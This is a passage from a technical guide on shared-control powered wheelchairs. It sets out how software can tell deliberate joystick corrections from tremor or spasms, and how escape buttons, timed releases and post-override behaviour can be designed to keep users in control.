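A good override trigger is how far the user pushes the stick against the software's turn, which in the running example means how far to the right. The difference between the two commands is a poor trigger because the autonomy command is -0.5, so a user who rests the stick at neutral already differs from it by 0.5. The dwell time is how long the push has to stay above the threshold before it counts.

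Suppose the chair uses linear blending with α = 0.6, which no push can overcome, and α drops to 0 when the override triggers. The next table compares settings for a full push and for a push of 0.6, the most that some users can manage. It also lists which of three involuntary movements would switch the assistance off:

- a 5 Hz tremor of 0.4 either way around neutral
- a spasm that holds the stick fully to the right for half a second
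- a lean that holds it at 0.6 for two seconds

| Filter | Threshold | Dwell time | False overrides | Override time, full push | Override time, push of 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | None | Tremor, spasm, lean | 0 s | 0 s |
| 2 Hz | 0.3 | None | Spasm, lean | 0.03 s | 0.06 s |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.3 | None | Spasm, lean | 0.11 s | 0.22 s |
| 2 Hz | 0.3 | 0.6 s | Lean | 0.63 s | 0.66 s |
| 0.5 Hz | 0.3 | 0.6 s | Spasm, lean | 0.71 s | 0.82 s |
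| 2 Hz | 0.7 | 0.6 s | None | 0.70 s | Never |
| 2 Hz | 0.3 | 2.1 s | None | 2.13 s | 2.16 s |

The lean passes both filters because it is slow. For two seconds it produces the same signal as a deliberate push of 0.6, so any filter that passes the push promptly also passes the lean. Raising the threshold to 0.7 blocks the lean, but the weaker user can then no longer correct the chair. A dwell time of 2.1 seconds blocks the lean for every user, but the chair then travels more than a metre before it yields.

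More filtering can also cause false overrides. The 0.5 Hz filter keeps the signal from the half-second spasm above the threshold for 0.7 seconds, so a dwell time of 0.6 seconds no longer prevents an override.

A dwell time of 0.2 seconds blocks tremor around neutral without any filter, because a 5 Hz tremor spends at most 0.1 seconds on one side before it swings back, and a 3 Hz tremor 0.17 seconds. The filter is necessary because the user keeps shaking during a correction. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and someone pushes to 0.6 with a tremor of 0.2. At 5 Hz the stick stays above the threshold for only 0.13 seconds at a time, and each dip restarts the clock, so the dwell time never completes, however long the user pushes. A 2 Hz filter shrinks the tremor to 0.07, which keeps the signal above 0.52 and lets the correction succeed.

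### Accumulating evidence

Restarting the clock at every dip throws away what the software has learned from the push so far. Sequential testing keeps it. The software adds up the evidence that a push is deliberate, sample by sample, and yields when the total reaches a bound:

new total = old total + ln(likelihood of the sample if deliberate / likelihood if involuntary)

If the total falls below zero, it returns to zero. The confidence-weighted schemes already accumulate evidence about goals in this way, but there a long approach to the doorway counts against the correction. Here it does not, because the total is close to zero when the correction begins. (Allowing for a change of goal has a similar effect on the belief.)

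For a simple version, suppose involuntary movement scatters around 0 and a deliberate push around 0.4, both with a standard deviation of 0.4. With these bell-shaped distributions, the evidence in one sample is:

evidence in nats = 2.5 × deflection − 0.5

A sample at 0.6 adds 1 nat of evidence, and a sample at 0.2 adds nothing. A tremor that swings 0.4 to the right adds 0.5 nats, but the swing back subtracts 1.5, so the total does not build up.

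The next table compares this sequential test, with a bound of 8.6 nats, to a threshold of 0.3 that the stick must exceed for six samples in a row. Both rules take 10 samples a second without a filter, and the user's hand keeps shaking during the push. The figures are approximate averages.

| User's average deflection | Threshold with dwell time | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 1.6 s | 1 s |
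| 0.4 | 5 s | 2 s |
| 0.3 | 13 s | 3 s |
| 0 (shaking only) | A false override every 16 minutes | A false override every hour |

The sequential test is faster for each of these pushes and gives fewer false overrides. Most importantly, weak users can still override the chair, though they have to push for longer. At 0.4, the correction takes about half of the 4 seconds available, whereas with the fixed threshold it would usually come too late for the fork.

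The comparison somewhat overstates the test's advantage. It assumes that the shaking in each sample is independent of the shaking in the last, which is not true of a real tremor, and a filter on the fixed threshold's input would narrow the gap. Correlated samples can also make the wheelchair yield too easily. If a designer raises the rate from 10 to 50 samples a second without scaling down the evidence from each, the test will count nearly the same reading five times.

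Spasms need an extra rule because half a second at full deflection adds 10 nats, enough to trigger the override. Limiting each sample to 1.5 nats reduces that total to 7.5, which is too little to trigger it, but a deliberate full push then takes 0.6 seconds to trigger the override instead of 0.5. The limit also makes statistical sense because, for someone who has spasms, a very large deflection is not much better evidence of intention than a moderately large one.

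The two-second lean still trips the override. If a person's leans and deliberate pushes look the same on the joystick, the likelihoods are equal and the evidence is zero, so no rule that uses only the joystick can separate them, but other sensors might. *Development of a Data Logger for Capturing Human-Machine Interaction* describes a recorder that can combine steering commands with readings from motion sensors on the body, for people with dyskinetic cerebral palsy who steer with their head and feet. If the trunk moves with the stick, a lean becomes more likely, although some users may lean on purpose to push harder. If a user's leans still can't be distinguished from deliberate pushes, a separate switch is the better way to override.

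### Choosing the bound by its consequences

Decision theory offers a reply to the objection by Song and colleagues that disagreement thresholds lack a theoretical justification. The chair should yield when:

probability that the push is deliberate × cost of ignoring it > probability that it is involuntary × cost of a false override

If ignoring a correction is four times as bad as a false override, the chair should yield once the probability that the push is deliberate exceeds 20%. Someone still has to judge how much worse one error is than the other, but the user and their clinician can discuss that more easily than a threshold of 0.3.

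Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, derived a threshold from costs for systems in which either the person or the software has full control. In simplified form, a takeover is worthwhile when:

extra future cost of leaving the software in control ≥ cost of taking over / p

Here p is the probability that the person takes control when the software has not offered it. If taking over carries a penalty of 1 unit, it has to avoid a penalty of 1.1 units when p is 0.9, but 2 units when p is 0.5. The resulting policy incurred a lower penalty than leaving either the human or the software in control throughout a task of holding a quadrotor drone at a set height.

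This answers only part of the objection, because the formula determines when a takeover is worthwhile but not whether a joystick movement was an attempt at one. Banik and Hovakimyan also did not fit p to real operators, which they leave to future work.

#### Making it easier to stop than to turn

The override threshold can be lower for stopping than for turning. An unintended stop usually delays the user by a few seconds, while an unintended turn can take the chair into a wall or another person.

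If a false stop is a tenth as harmful as a false turn, the bound for a backward pull can drop by 2.3 nats (the logarithm of 10), from 8.6 to 6.3. A pull of 0.6 then succeeds about 0.2 seconds sooner, but a false stop occurs about every six minutes of shaking instead of every hour. Many users would find that too often for such a small gain. The lower bound is more useful to someone whose pull reaches only 0.3, since it saves them nearly a second.

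Which direction should be easier depends on the person. *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics* reports that some users find pulling a joystick easier than pushing it, so technicians sometimes swap forward and reverse. If someone's spasms also pull the arm towards the body, backwards may be the wrong direction for an easy stop. It would also be a poor choice in the middle of a road.

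Xi and Shino (2020), in *Shared Control of an Electric Wheelchair Considering Physical Functions and Driving Motivation*, also treat driving straight and turning separately, because people with severe disabilities control the two very differently. The wheelchair learns one weight for the user's speed and another for the user's turning.

### Break-away rules and soft overrides

*Autonomy Infused Teleoperation with Application to BCI Manipulation* (Muelling, Venkatraman and colleagues, 2015) blends the user's commands with the software's and adds a break-away rule. Two people with tetraplegia controlled a robot arm through brain implants, which produce especially noisy commands. The software's share of control rose smoothly with its confidence in the inferred grasp, but the user always kept a minimum share, adapted to that person. When the user's command differed greatly from the software's,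 the user's share rose above a safety threshold so that they could break away.

Muelling and colleagues do not say how large the difference had to be or how much control the rule returned. In the running example, the rule would have to give the user at least 47% of the control for a full push to reach the desk, and at least 64% for a push of 0.6. A break-away rule that returns half of the control would therefore work for the user who pushes fully but not for the one who pushes at 0.6.

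In a soft override, the weight given to the user's input rises gradually instead of jumping at a single point. Smith and colleagues' robot arm uses one that responds to disagreement, force and unfamiliar situations. They measured how quickly people regained control in a simulated coffee-making task, both with all three signals and with some removed.

| What lowers the software's weight | Median time to regain control |
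|---|---|
| Any intervention (full handover to the person) | 0.15 s |
| Disagreement, force and unfamiliarity | 0.20 s |
| Disagreement and force | 0.28 s |
| Unfamiliarity alone | 0.33 s |
| Disagreement alone | 0.85 s |
| Force alone | 1.02 s |
| Nothing (α fixed at 0.5) | 1.15 s |

The complete soft override was almost as fast as a full handover. The 0.28 seconds may be more relevant for a wheelchair, because a chair that confidently picks the wrong doorway in a familiar corridor would detect nothing unfamiliar. Even so, using disagreement and force together was three times as fast as using either alone.

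Smith and colleagues stopped the clock when the executed movement came within 20% of the direction and speed the person had asked for. That cannot happen while α is fixed at 0.5 and the software is pulling the other way, so these are not quite override times, and the 1.15 seconds probably shows how long the software took to correct its guess. The people operating the arm in this comparison were also trained demonstrators, and the test did not include tremor or spasm.

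When a brief spasm triggers a soft override, the assistance decreases for a moment instead of switching off. But smoothing provides the only dwell time, so a soft override works better for people whose strongest movements are deliberate than for people with forceful spasms and weak voluntary pushes.

*Human-Centered Shared Autonomy for Motor Planning, Learning, and Control Applications* describes assistance that increases when the user issues erratic commands or takes too long. This helps someone who is struggling to follow the right route. But a user struggling against the software's wrong guess also pushes erratically and takes a long time, so the chair would become harder to correct as they tried. Designers who use this rule should switch it off while the user and the software disagree about direction.

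### Fitting the override to one person

Song and colleagues' other objection is that a command above the threshold may still be unintended. No threshold can rule this out, but one fitted to the user makes it less common. In wheelchair research, the idea of adapting to the user goes back at least to a Bayesian framework by Demeester and colleagues. As Song and colleagues describe it, the framework accounts for the individual user's characteristics both when estimating what the user wants and when deciding how to assist. In such a model, a push of 0.4 is strong evidence of intent if the user can only reach 0.5, but weak evidence if the user's tremor often takes the stick that far.

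#### Learning what a person's slips look like

*Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (Gopinath, Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) shows how to collect the data for such a model. Ten people used a sip-and-puff control, which distinguishes hard breaths from soft ones. A screen prompted them to give a command, such as a soft puff, within five seconds. The researchers compared the prompts with what the device registered to measure how often each person's intended command came out as a different one. A separate test measured how well the participants remembered which breath did what.

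While a person steered a simulated robot, the software combined these error rates with its predictions of the next actions. When it classified a command as a slip with high confidence, it blocked the command or replaced it with the one the person probably meant. When its confidence was low, it passed the command on unchanged.

For example, suppose a hard puff registers 20% of the time when someone intends a soft one, and 90% of the time when they intend a hard one. If the situation makes them 9 times as likely to intend a soft puff as a hard one, the probability that a registered hard puff is a slip is 67%, and a cautious system lets the command through. If they are 99 times as likely to intend a soft puff, the probability is 96%, and the system blocks or replaces the command.

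The assistance significantly reduced task time, workload and frustration. But the participants followed predefined paths, so the software had a good basis for predicting their actions. When a wheelchair has guessed the wrong goal, its predictions are wrong too, and it could classify a real correction as a slip with high confidence. The error rates measured in the prompted test would still be useful, but the predicted actions should count for much less in an override than in ordinary driving.

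A generic noise model is a poor substitute for measurements of the user's own tremor. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) argues that an accurate model of the user's noise makes it possible to calibrate assistance thresholds. Its own model comes from 798 cursor paths that people steered by EEG, and it assumes pink noise, which is strongest at low frequencies. Tremor has most of its energy around one frequency, so an override tuned in simulation on pink noise might perform quite differently with a person who has tremor.

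#### Good days and bad days

The right threshold may change with the user's symptoms. In a questionnaire in *Feature determination from powered wheelchair user joystick input characteristics*, 11 powered wheelchair users rated their symptoms on a good day and on a bad one. Six reported worse tremor or spasms on the bad day, and all 11 reported greater muscle weakness. For those six, involuntary movements may grow while deliberate pushes shrink, leaving less room for a threshold between them. A threshold set on a good day is therefore likely to be too high for bad days, when the user needs it most.

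Xi and Shino add that the surrounding temperature and the way a person with very little strength holds the control can change how well they operate it. Some people's abilities decline so fast that they can no longer use a control properly by the time its developers finish adapting it.

Technicians already scale joysticks for users with weak hands, so that half the normal travel, for example, gives full speed. The software should apply the override threshold to the scaled signal, or the user may never reach it. But scaling amplifies tremor as much as the push, so it does not make the two easier to tell apart.

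Frequent visits from a technician are unrealistic for most users, and some users do not report problems because they fear losing the chair. The chair therefore has to do some of the recalibration itself. If the software learns from its own decisions, treating every push that failed to trigger the override as involuntary, a weak user's failed corrections will lead it to classify pushes of that size as noise and raise the threshold further. Short prompted tests avoid this because the intended movement is known.

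### A tuning procedure

The steps below use a threshold and a dwell time, which most engineers can add to an existing chair. The example user is invented and has a 5 Hz tremor of 0.2, spasms lasting up to 0.4 seconds, and a reach of 0.5 on a bad day.

1. **Record the joystick at home for several days**, at 50 samples a second, with an accelerometer on the chair. Ask the user to note bad days and to mark spasms afterwards if they can.

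2. **Find the slowest tremor, the longest spasm and the resting position of the stick.** Correct the resting position first, because an offset shifts the threshold on both sides. If the involuntary movements include leans of a second or more, plan for a separate switch.

3. **Measure the user's reach in each direction with prompted pushes**, on a bad day if possible. Use the weakest direction.

4. **Choose the highest filter cut-off that keeps a shaky push above the threshold.** Start at 2 Hz, which reduces the example user's tremor from 0.2 to 0.07.

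5. **Set the threshold at about half of the bad-day reach**, which is 0.25 here. The filtered tremor stays well below it at rest and does not bring a push of 0.5 down to it.

6. **Set the dwell time just above the longest spasm, as it appears after the filter.** The 0.4-second spasm stays above the threshold for 0.49 seconds, so the dwell time is 0.5 seconds.

7. **Add up the delays.** The override takes 0.56 seconds for a push of 0.5. With 0.6 seconds for the user to react and 0.3 for the chair to respond, the correction takes about 1.5 seconds, well within the 3.4 seconds before the chair has to brake for the fork. If the total is too long, slow the chair near forks or lower the autonomy weight before shortening the dwell time.

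8. **Replay the recordings, then test with goal switches.** Count false overrides per hour of driving and the share of corrections that never succeed. If one can only improve at the expense of the other, replace the threshold and dwell time with a sequential test.

9. **Try a lower threshold for stopping**, and keep it if the user does not mind the extra false stops.

10. **Repeat the prompted pushes regularly**, for example for a minute at the start of each day, and let the software adjust the threshold within limits that the clinician has set. If the user's reach falls so low that the threshold would have to lie within the tremor, the chair should alert the user or a carer instead of continuing to adjust.

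## Escape inputs: buttons, reversing and timed release

For some users, no joystick threshold can separate a correction from an involuntary movement. They need an escape input, a separate action that suspends the assistance whatever goal the software has inferred. Strong, steady drivers need one too, because pushing the joystick can fail under any of the four kinds of arbitration. The autonomy weight may be too high, the user's goal may be missing from the software's list, a smoothness penalty may keep the planned path on the wrong side of a wall, or a filter may block movement toward an obstacle that isn't there.

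An escape input has to work in all these cases, so the software must not weigh it against a belief or a cost. It should also work when the software fails. According to Mobility Management, LUCI's low-level firmware disables the system if it malfunctions. After a severe failure, an automatic switch closes so that the user can still drive the chair.

### Comparing the inputs

The times below are rough estimates of how long each input takes once the user has decided to act. They exclude the chair's braking time.

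| Input | User's actions | Time | Reach and strength | Accidental use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Releasing the joystick | 1 | 0.2 s | None, but the hand must be able to let go | Common, but usually causes only a short stop |
| Pulling back | 1 | 0.3–0.5 s | Enough strength to pass a threshold | Likely if spasms bend the arm |
| Button on the control panel | 3 (leave the joystick, press, return) | 1–2 s | Reach to the panel and an accurate finger | Unlikely |
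| External switch | 1 | 0.5 s | One reliable movement of the head, elbow, knee or foot | Depends on where it is |
| Spoken command | 1 | 1–2 s | Clear speech and a fairly quiet room | Other people's speech may trigger it |
| Carer's control | None, or a call for help | Several seconds | A carer close by | Unlikely |

Letting go of the joystick does not end the assistance, but if the chair then stops, the user has time to end it. ISO standards require manufacturers to publish the minimum braking distance from full speed after the user lets go, and Mobility Management (2021) lists 6.6 to 9.2 feet (2.0 to 2.8 m) for four Permobil models. Someone who lets go at full speed 2 m before the fork may therefore still reach it.

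In latched driving, the chair keeps moving forward after the user releases the control, and the user only gives turn commands. Sip-and-puff users commonly drive this way. Permobil's *Power Platform R-net LCD (CJSM2)* (2024) explains that a chair with latched driving usually has an emergency stop switch, and that a symbol flashes on the display if someone operates or disconnects it. The switch usually plugs into the socket for an external profile switch, so an installer adding an override switch may need another connection.

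Pulling back on the joystick can reverse the chair as well as stop it. Carlson and Demiris, for example, let users reverse out of a wrong target. But a user who pulls back may want either to stop or to reverse, and some users cannot look behind them. A cautious rule is to stop at the first pull and reverse only if the user returns the stick to neutral and pulls again.

A button on the control panel is hard to press by accident, but the user often has to press it with the hand that is steering. In the trial by Loke and colleagues, the man with cerebral palsy steered with his left hand and held a sight cane in his right, so he had no free hand for a button.

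The time a button takes matters because most people will probably try the joystick first. In the running example, the user has 3.4 seconds before the chair must start braking gently for the fork. If the user takes 0.6 seconds to notice the error and then pushes the stick without effect for 1.5 seconds, 1.3 seconds remain, which is enough for a switch beside the head but not for a panel button that takes 1.5 seconds. If the chair stops whenever the user lets go, the slower button is good enough, because the user can stop first and then press it.

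External switches suit people who cannot reach the panel. For REACT, Loke and colleagues used adaptive gaming equipment, which let them place a switch wherever a participant could press it comfortably. LUCI supports an external override switch directly.

A carer's control can help when the user is too tired or unwell to operate any switch. Ottobock makes one that has its own joystick and on/off button and can work alongside the user's control. With two controls, the user needs to know which one is active. Permobil's system shows an "in focus" symbol on the active control. But the carer decides when to intervene, and may prefer the software's choice to the user's.

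The chair's power switch is a last resort. VELA's *Quick Guide R-Net* (2010) warns against using it to stop the chair except in an emergency, because this may shorten the life of the drive components. Switching off also leaves the user unable to drive until they switch the chair on again.

### What users do when they want the chair to stop

The best evidence on users with cognitive impairment comes from a study of ten care-home residents aged 62 to 98. In *Intelligent wheelchair control strategies for older adults with cognitive impairment*, Viswanathan, Zambalde and colleagues (2016) had them try a chair in three modes while a researcher simulated the software with a wireless joystick. In automatic mode the chair drove itself, and participants could stop it by pulling back their own joystick or telling the researcher to stop.

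As the chair approached a table, some participants yelled "stop!", waved their hands or reached over and tapped the table. The chair was moving slowly and the operator was steering it almost perfectly, so they were reacting to fear of a collision rather than a real error. Viswanathan and colleagues do not report how often people pulled back instead, but the waving and tapping suggest that a frightened person may not use the input they have learned. A chair without a human operator would need a way to recognise these gestures.

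Speech may be a useful extra input for some people, though one participant worried that others would wonder what she was talking about if she gave her chair voice commands. The same participant often fell asleep in automatic mode. A sleeping user cannot press a button or call out, but their hand may relax. Viswanathan and colleagues suggest testing a mode in which the chair steers itself only while the user pushes the joystick, in any direction, and stops when they let go. The user would have little to remember, but the chair would keep moving if their hand stayed clenched in a spasm.

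Participants wanted to be able to reject the chair's choice of destination as well as stop the chair. One said the automatic mode would have to let him change his mind. Another wanted the chair to go where she wanted "even if it was the wrong thing", as long as it did not hurt anyone. Cognitive impairment is therefore a poor reason for leaving out the escape input, though it may be a reason to keep collision protection on after the user presses it.

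Powered wheelchair users without severe cognitive impairment also disagree about how much to rely on their own reactions. In *Exploring Powered Wheelchair Users and Their Caregivers’ Perspectives*, a 22-year-old man with muscular dystrophy wanted automatic help because he thought he might not be quick enough to press an emergency button or let go of the joystick. Slow reactions would also make it harder for him to escape a wrong guess by the wheelchair. A 25-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis expected to be faster with her own controls than by pressing a touch screen and waiting for a response. Both had only watched a four-minute video of a smart wheelchair and were not speaking from experience of using one.

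No study appears to have measured how often wheelchair users manage to operate an override in time. The study by Loke and colleagues included four wheelchair users and two working override buttons, but its main results do not include how often anyone pressed them.

### LUCI's button and REACT's button

LUCI's override button is just above the joystick. According to Mobility Management (2021), one press suspends both collision and drop-off protection for 20 seconds, or until the user presses the button again. A blue light blinks while protection is suspended. Software updates may change these details, so a therapist should check the button functions page in LUCI's current user manual.

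The makers encourage people to use the button and promise that the user can always override LUCI. But Mobility Management's *LUCI In The Real World* (2021) also reports that they want LUCI to drive so well that users forget the button exists. Better driving would mean fewer false alarms, but users who have forgotten the button will not find it quickly when one occurs, so regular practice becomes more important as the software improves.

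A user with tremor may press the button twice by accident. The second press then cancels the first, and the chair stays blocked. A designer can prevent this by making the chair ignore further presses for about half a second.

REACT has its own button, which stops the chair from choosing a different heading but leaves LUCI on. LUCI's button switches off both. Loke and colleagues offered two versions of the REACT button, and each participant chose one for the whole study:

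- With the manual toggle, REACT stays off until the user presses again.
- With the opt-out, REACT comes back on after 30 seconds.

The toggle suits someone who wants to drive for a while without redirection. Five minutes without it takes two presses with the toggle but ten with the 30-second opt-out. The opt-out is better for someone who might forget to turn the assistance back on, and it limits the effect of accidental presses. Twenty accidental presses in an hour would suspend the assistance for at most 10 minutes, while a single accidental press of a toggle could leave it off all day. Because nobody tried both versions, the study does not show which works better.

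A tablet on the chair showed whether REACT was on and which way it was steering. A toggle needs some feedback of this kind, since the same press can have opposite effects. Sound may be less welcome: in Viswanathan and colleagues' study, one participant found the chair's spoken messages frustrating throughout.

### How long a release should last

In LUCI's 20 seconds without protection against collisions or drop-offs, a chair travels 10 m at 0.5 m/s, or 31 m at about 3.5 mph (1.6 m/s), the speed at which LUCI's makers test everyday driving. In REACT's 30 seconds, a chair would travel 15 m at 0.5 m/s, but LUCI still slows or stops it.

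A short timer can also run out before the user has finished a maneuver. Suppose a user pushes a door open at 0.1 m/s and has to travel 2.5 m before the back of the chair is clear of it. This takes 25 seconds, so a 20-second override ends with the chair still in the doorway. On LUCI, pressing the button again after 19 seconds ends the override instead of extending it, so the user has to press twice, or wait for the light to stop blinking and then press. A way to add time, such as holding the button, would avoid this.

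The end of the timer can also be dangerous. If protection returns when the chair is 0.5 m from a kerb and moving at 1.5 m/s, the chair would have to brake at 2.25 m/s² to stop in time, compared with 0.25 m/s² if it were moving at 0.5 m/s. LUCI avoids emergency braking, and Mobility Management notes that momentum can carry a fast chair into a detected drop-off before it stops.

Limiting speed during the override therefore does more for safety than shortening the override. However, people in *Effects of deceleration profiles and driving speed on usability and user perception* found low speeds less convenient than 5 km/h, although they felt safer. A low limit seems acceptable for a few metres of docking, but it would be a nuisance to someone crossing a car park after a sensor fault.

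Measuring the release by distance can solve part of the timing problem. A release of 3 m lasts 30 seconds at 0.1 m/s but 6 seconds at 0.5 m/s, so careful manoeuvres get more time. The release also needs a time limit for when the chair stands still, because otherwise a user who transfers to a bed could return the next morning to a chair without protection.

### Releasing only what is wrong

Switching everything off is more than most corrections need. If the chair is steering for the wrong doorway, the user has no reason to give up protection against a kerb. A designer can match the release to the error:

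| What the user wants | What to release | What stays on |
|---|---|---|
| To go somewhere else | The wrong goal | Help towards other goals, and all protection |
| To steer without help | All steering assistance | Collision and drop-off protection |
| To touch a desk or push a door | The stop before contact | A crawling speed limit and drop-off protection |
| To drive after a sensor fault or a false drop-off | Everything | Preferably a speed limit |

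REACT's button releases only the steering. With LUCI, a user who wants to brace the chair against a desk has to press a button that also removes drop-off protection.

Viswanathan and colleagues' chair could get closer to obstacles without a button. In its basic safety mode, it stopped 0.3 m from an obstacle, but in parking tasks the user could then continue at a very slow "docking" speed. This worked because the operator knew the task was to park. A chair that has no information about the task could allow the same speed after a button press, or at any obstacle that is not a person or a drop-off.

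Touch sensors could make slow contact safer. *Evaluation of an intelligent wheelchair system for older adults with cognitive impairments* describes a skirt that detects light pressure and stops the chair from moving towards the object. A user could then touch a desk but not push open a door, so the release would have to allow more force as well as contact.

One button can offer several kinds of release. A single press could drop the steering assistance and allow slow contact, while holding the button for two seconds could release everything. Someone with memory problems may do better with a switch that always does the same thing. For most such users, it is probably best for that switch to drop the steering assistance and allow slow contact, with the full release left to a carer.

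### What the chair should remember afterwards

Suppose the user escapes from the wrong doorway and starts turning towards the desk. If the software still predicts the doorway as the goal when the release ends, it will steer back there. With a user command of +0.4, an autonomy command of -0.5 and an autonomy weight that jumps from 0 to 0.6, the executed command changes from +0.40 to -0.14 in a single update.

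Treating the press as one more piece of evidence is not enough, because it may not overturn a wrong guess when the software is very confident. If a press is 50 times as likely when the software has the wrong goal as when it has the right one, Bayes' rule lowers a belief of 0.95 to 0.28, but a belief of 0.999 only to 0.95. In the second case, the chair would keep heading for the goal the user had just rejected.

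Setting the belief in the rejected goal to 0.01 works at first, but the allowance for a change of goal can raise it again. If the system updates 10 times a second and allows a 1% chance of a switch at each update, the belief climbs back to 0.44 when the user rests for 10 seconds. It is safer to exclude the rejected goal completely until the chair has moved a few metres away or the user steers steadily towards the goal again. The exclusion should be temporary because the doorway may lead to the user's own bedroom.

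When the probabilities must sum to 1, excluding one goal raises the probabilities of the others. If the list contains only the doorway and a cupboard, removing the doorway gives the cupboard a probability of 1, even though the user wants the desk. The list therefore needs an entry for "none of these", which gives the user full control. If the user keeps steering towards the doorway after excluding it, they may have pressed the button by accident, and the software can restore the doorway as a goal.

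When the chair stops for a false hazard, the software could record where the user pressed the override button. Ten harmless overrides beside the same shiny cabinet are good evidence that the cabinet causes false readings. But a person may be standing there next time, so the software should only replace the stop with a crawl, and it should never learn to ignore a drop-off.

Steering assistance should also return gently. According to Permobil's *User manual Compact Joystick R-net* (2009), a user who pushes the joystick while switching the chair on must release and centre it before driving. A smart chair could likewise wait for the joystick to return to neutral, then raise the autonomy weight over a second or two. Collision protection should not wait, because someone who never lets go of the joystick would drive without it indefinitely.

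### What standards require

Apart from braking distances, standards offer little specific guidance on overrides. ISO 7176-14 covers the power and control systems of electric wheelchairs. Of the two general medical-device standards that also apply, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to analyse and control risks, and IEC 62366-1 requires them to evaluate whether people can use a device safely. None of the three appears to set a release time, a switch position or a rule for restoring shared control, so a manufacturer has to justify a 20-second timer through its own risk analysis and user tests.

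### Choosing an escape input for one user

1. **Find a movement that works on a bad day.** Try the head, elbow, knee, foot and voice, and prefer one that leaves the steering hand free. Prompt the user 20 times and record how often and how quickly they succeed.
2. **Count accidental presses.** Mount the switch at home for a few days without connecting it to the assistance, and log every press. If spasms set it off, move it or require a longer press.
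3. **Check that the user can stop the chair.** If releasing the control does not stop it, or the user cannot reliably let go, fit a separate stop switch.
4. **Choose the smallest release that covers the user's needs.** Ask about doors, vans and transfers, and decide who can switch off drop-off protection.
5. **Time the user's slowest everyday manoeuvre.** Set the release somewhat longer than that, and limit the speed until it ends.
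6. **Choose how the protection comes back.** Avoid a toggle if the user may forget it, unless someone else checks the chair.
7. **Make the current state obvious.** Ask the user to say whether the assistance is on, using only the light, sound or vibration they will have in daily use.
8. **Practise with deliberate wrong guesses.** One of Viswanathan and colleagues' participants seemed more confident in the steering assistance after deliberately trying to drive into obstacles, and practising an escape may build trust in the same way.
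9. **Test again a week later without a reminder.** If the user waves, shouts or only pushes the joystick harder, choose an input closer to what they did.
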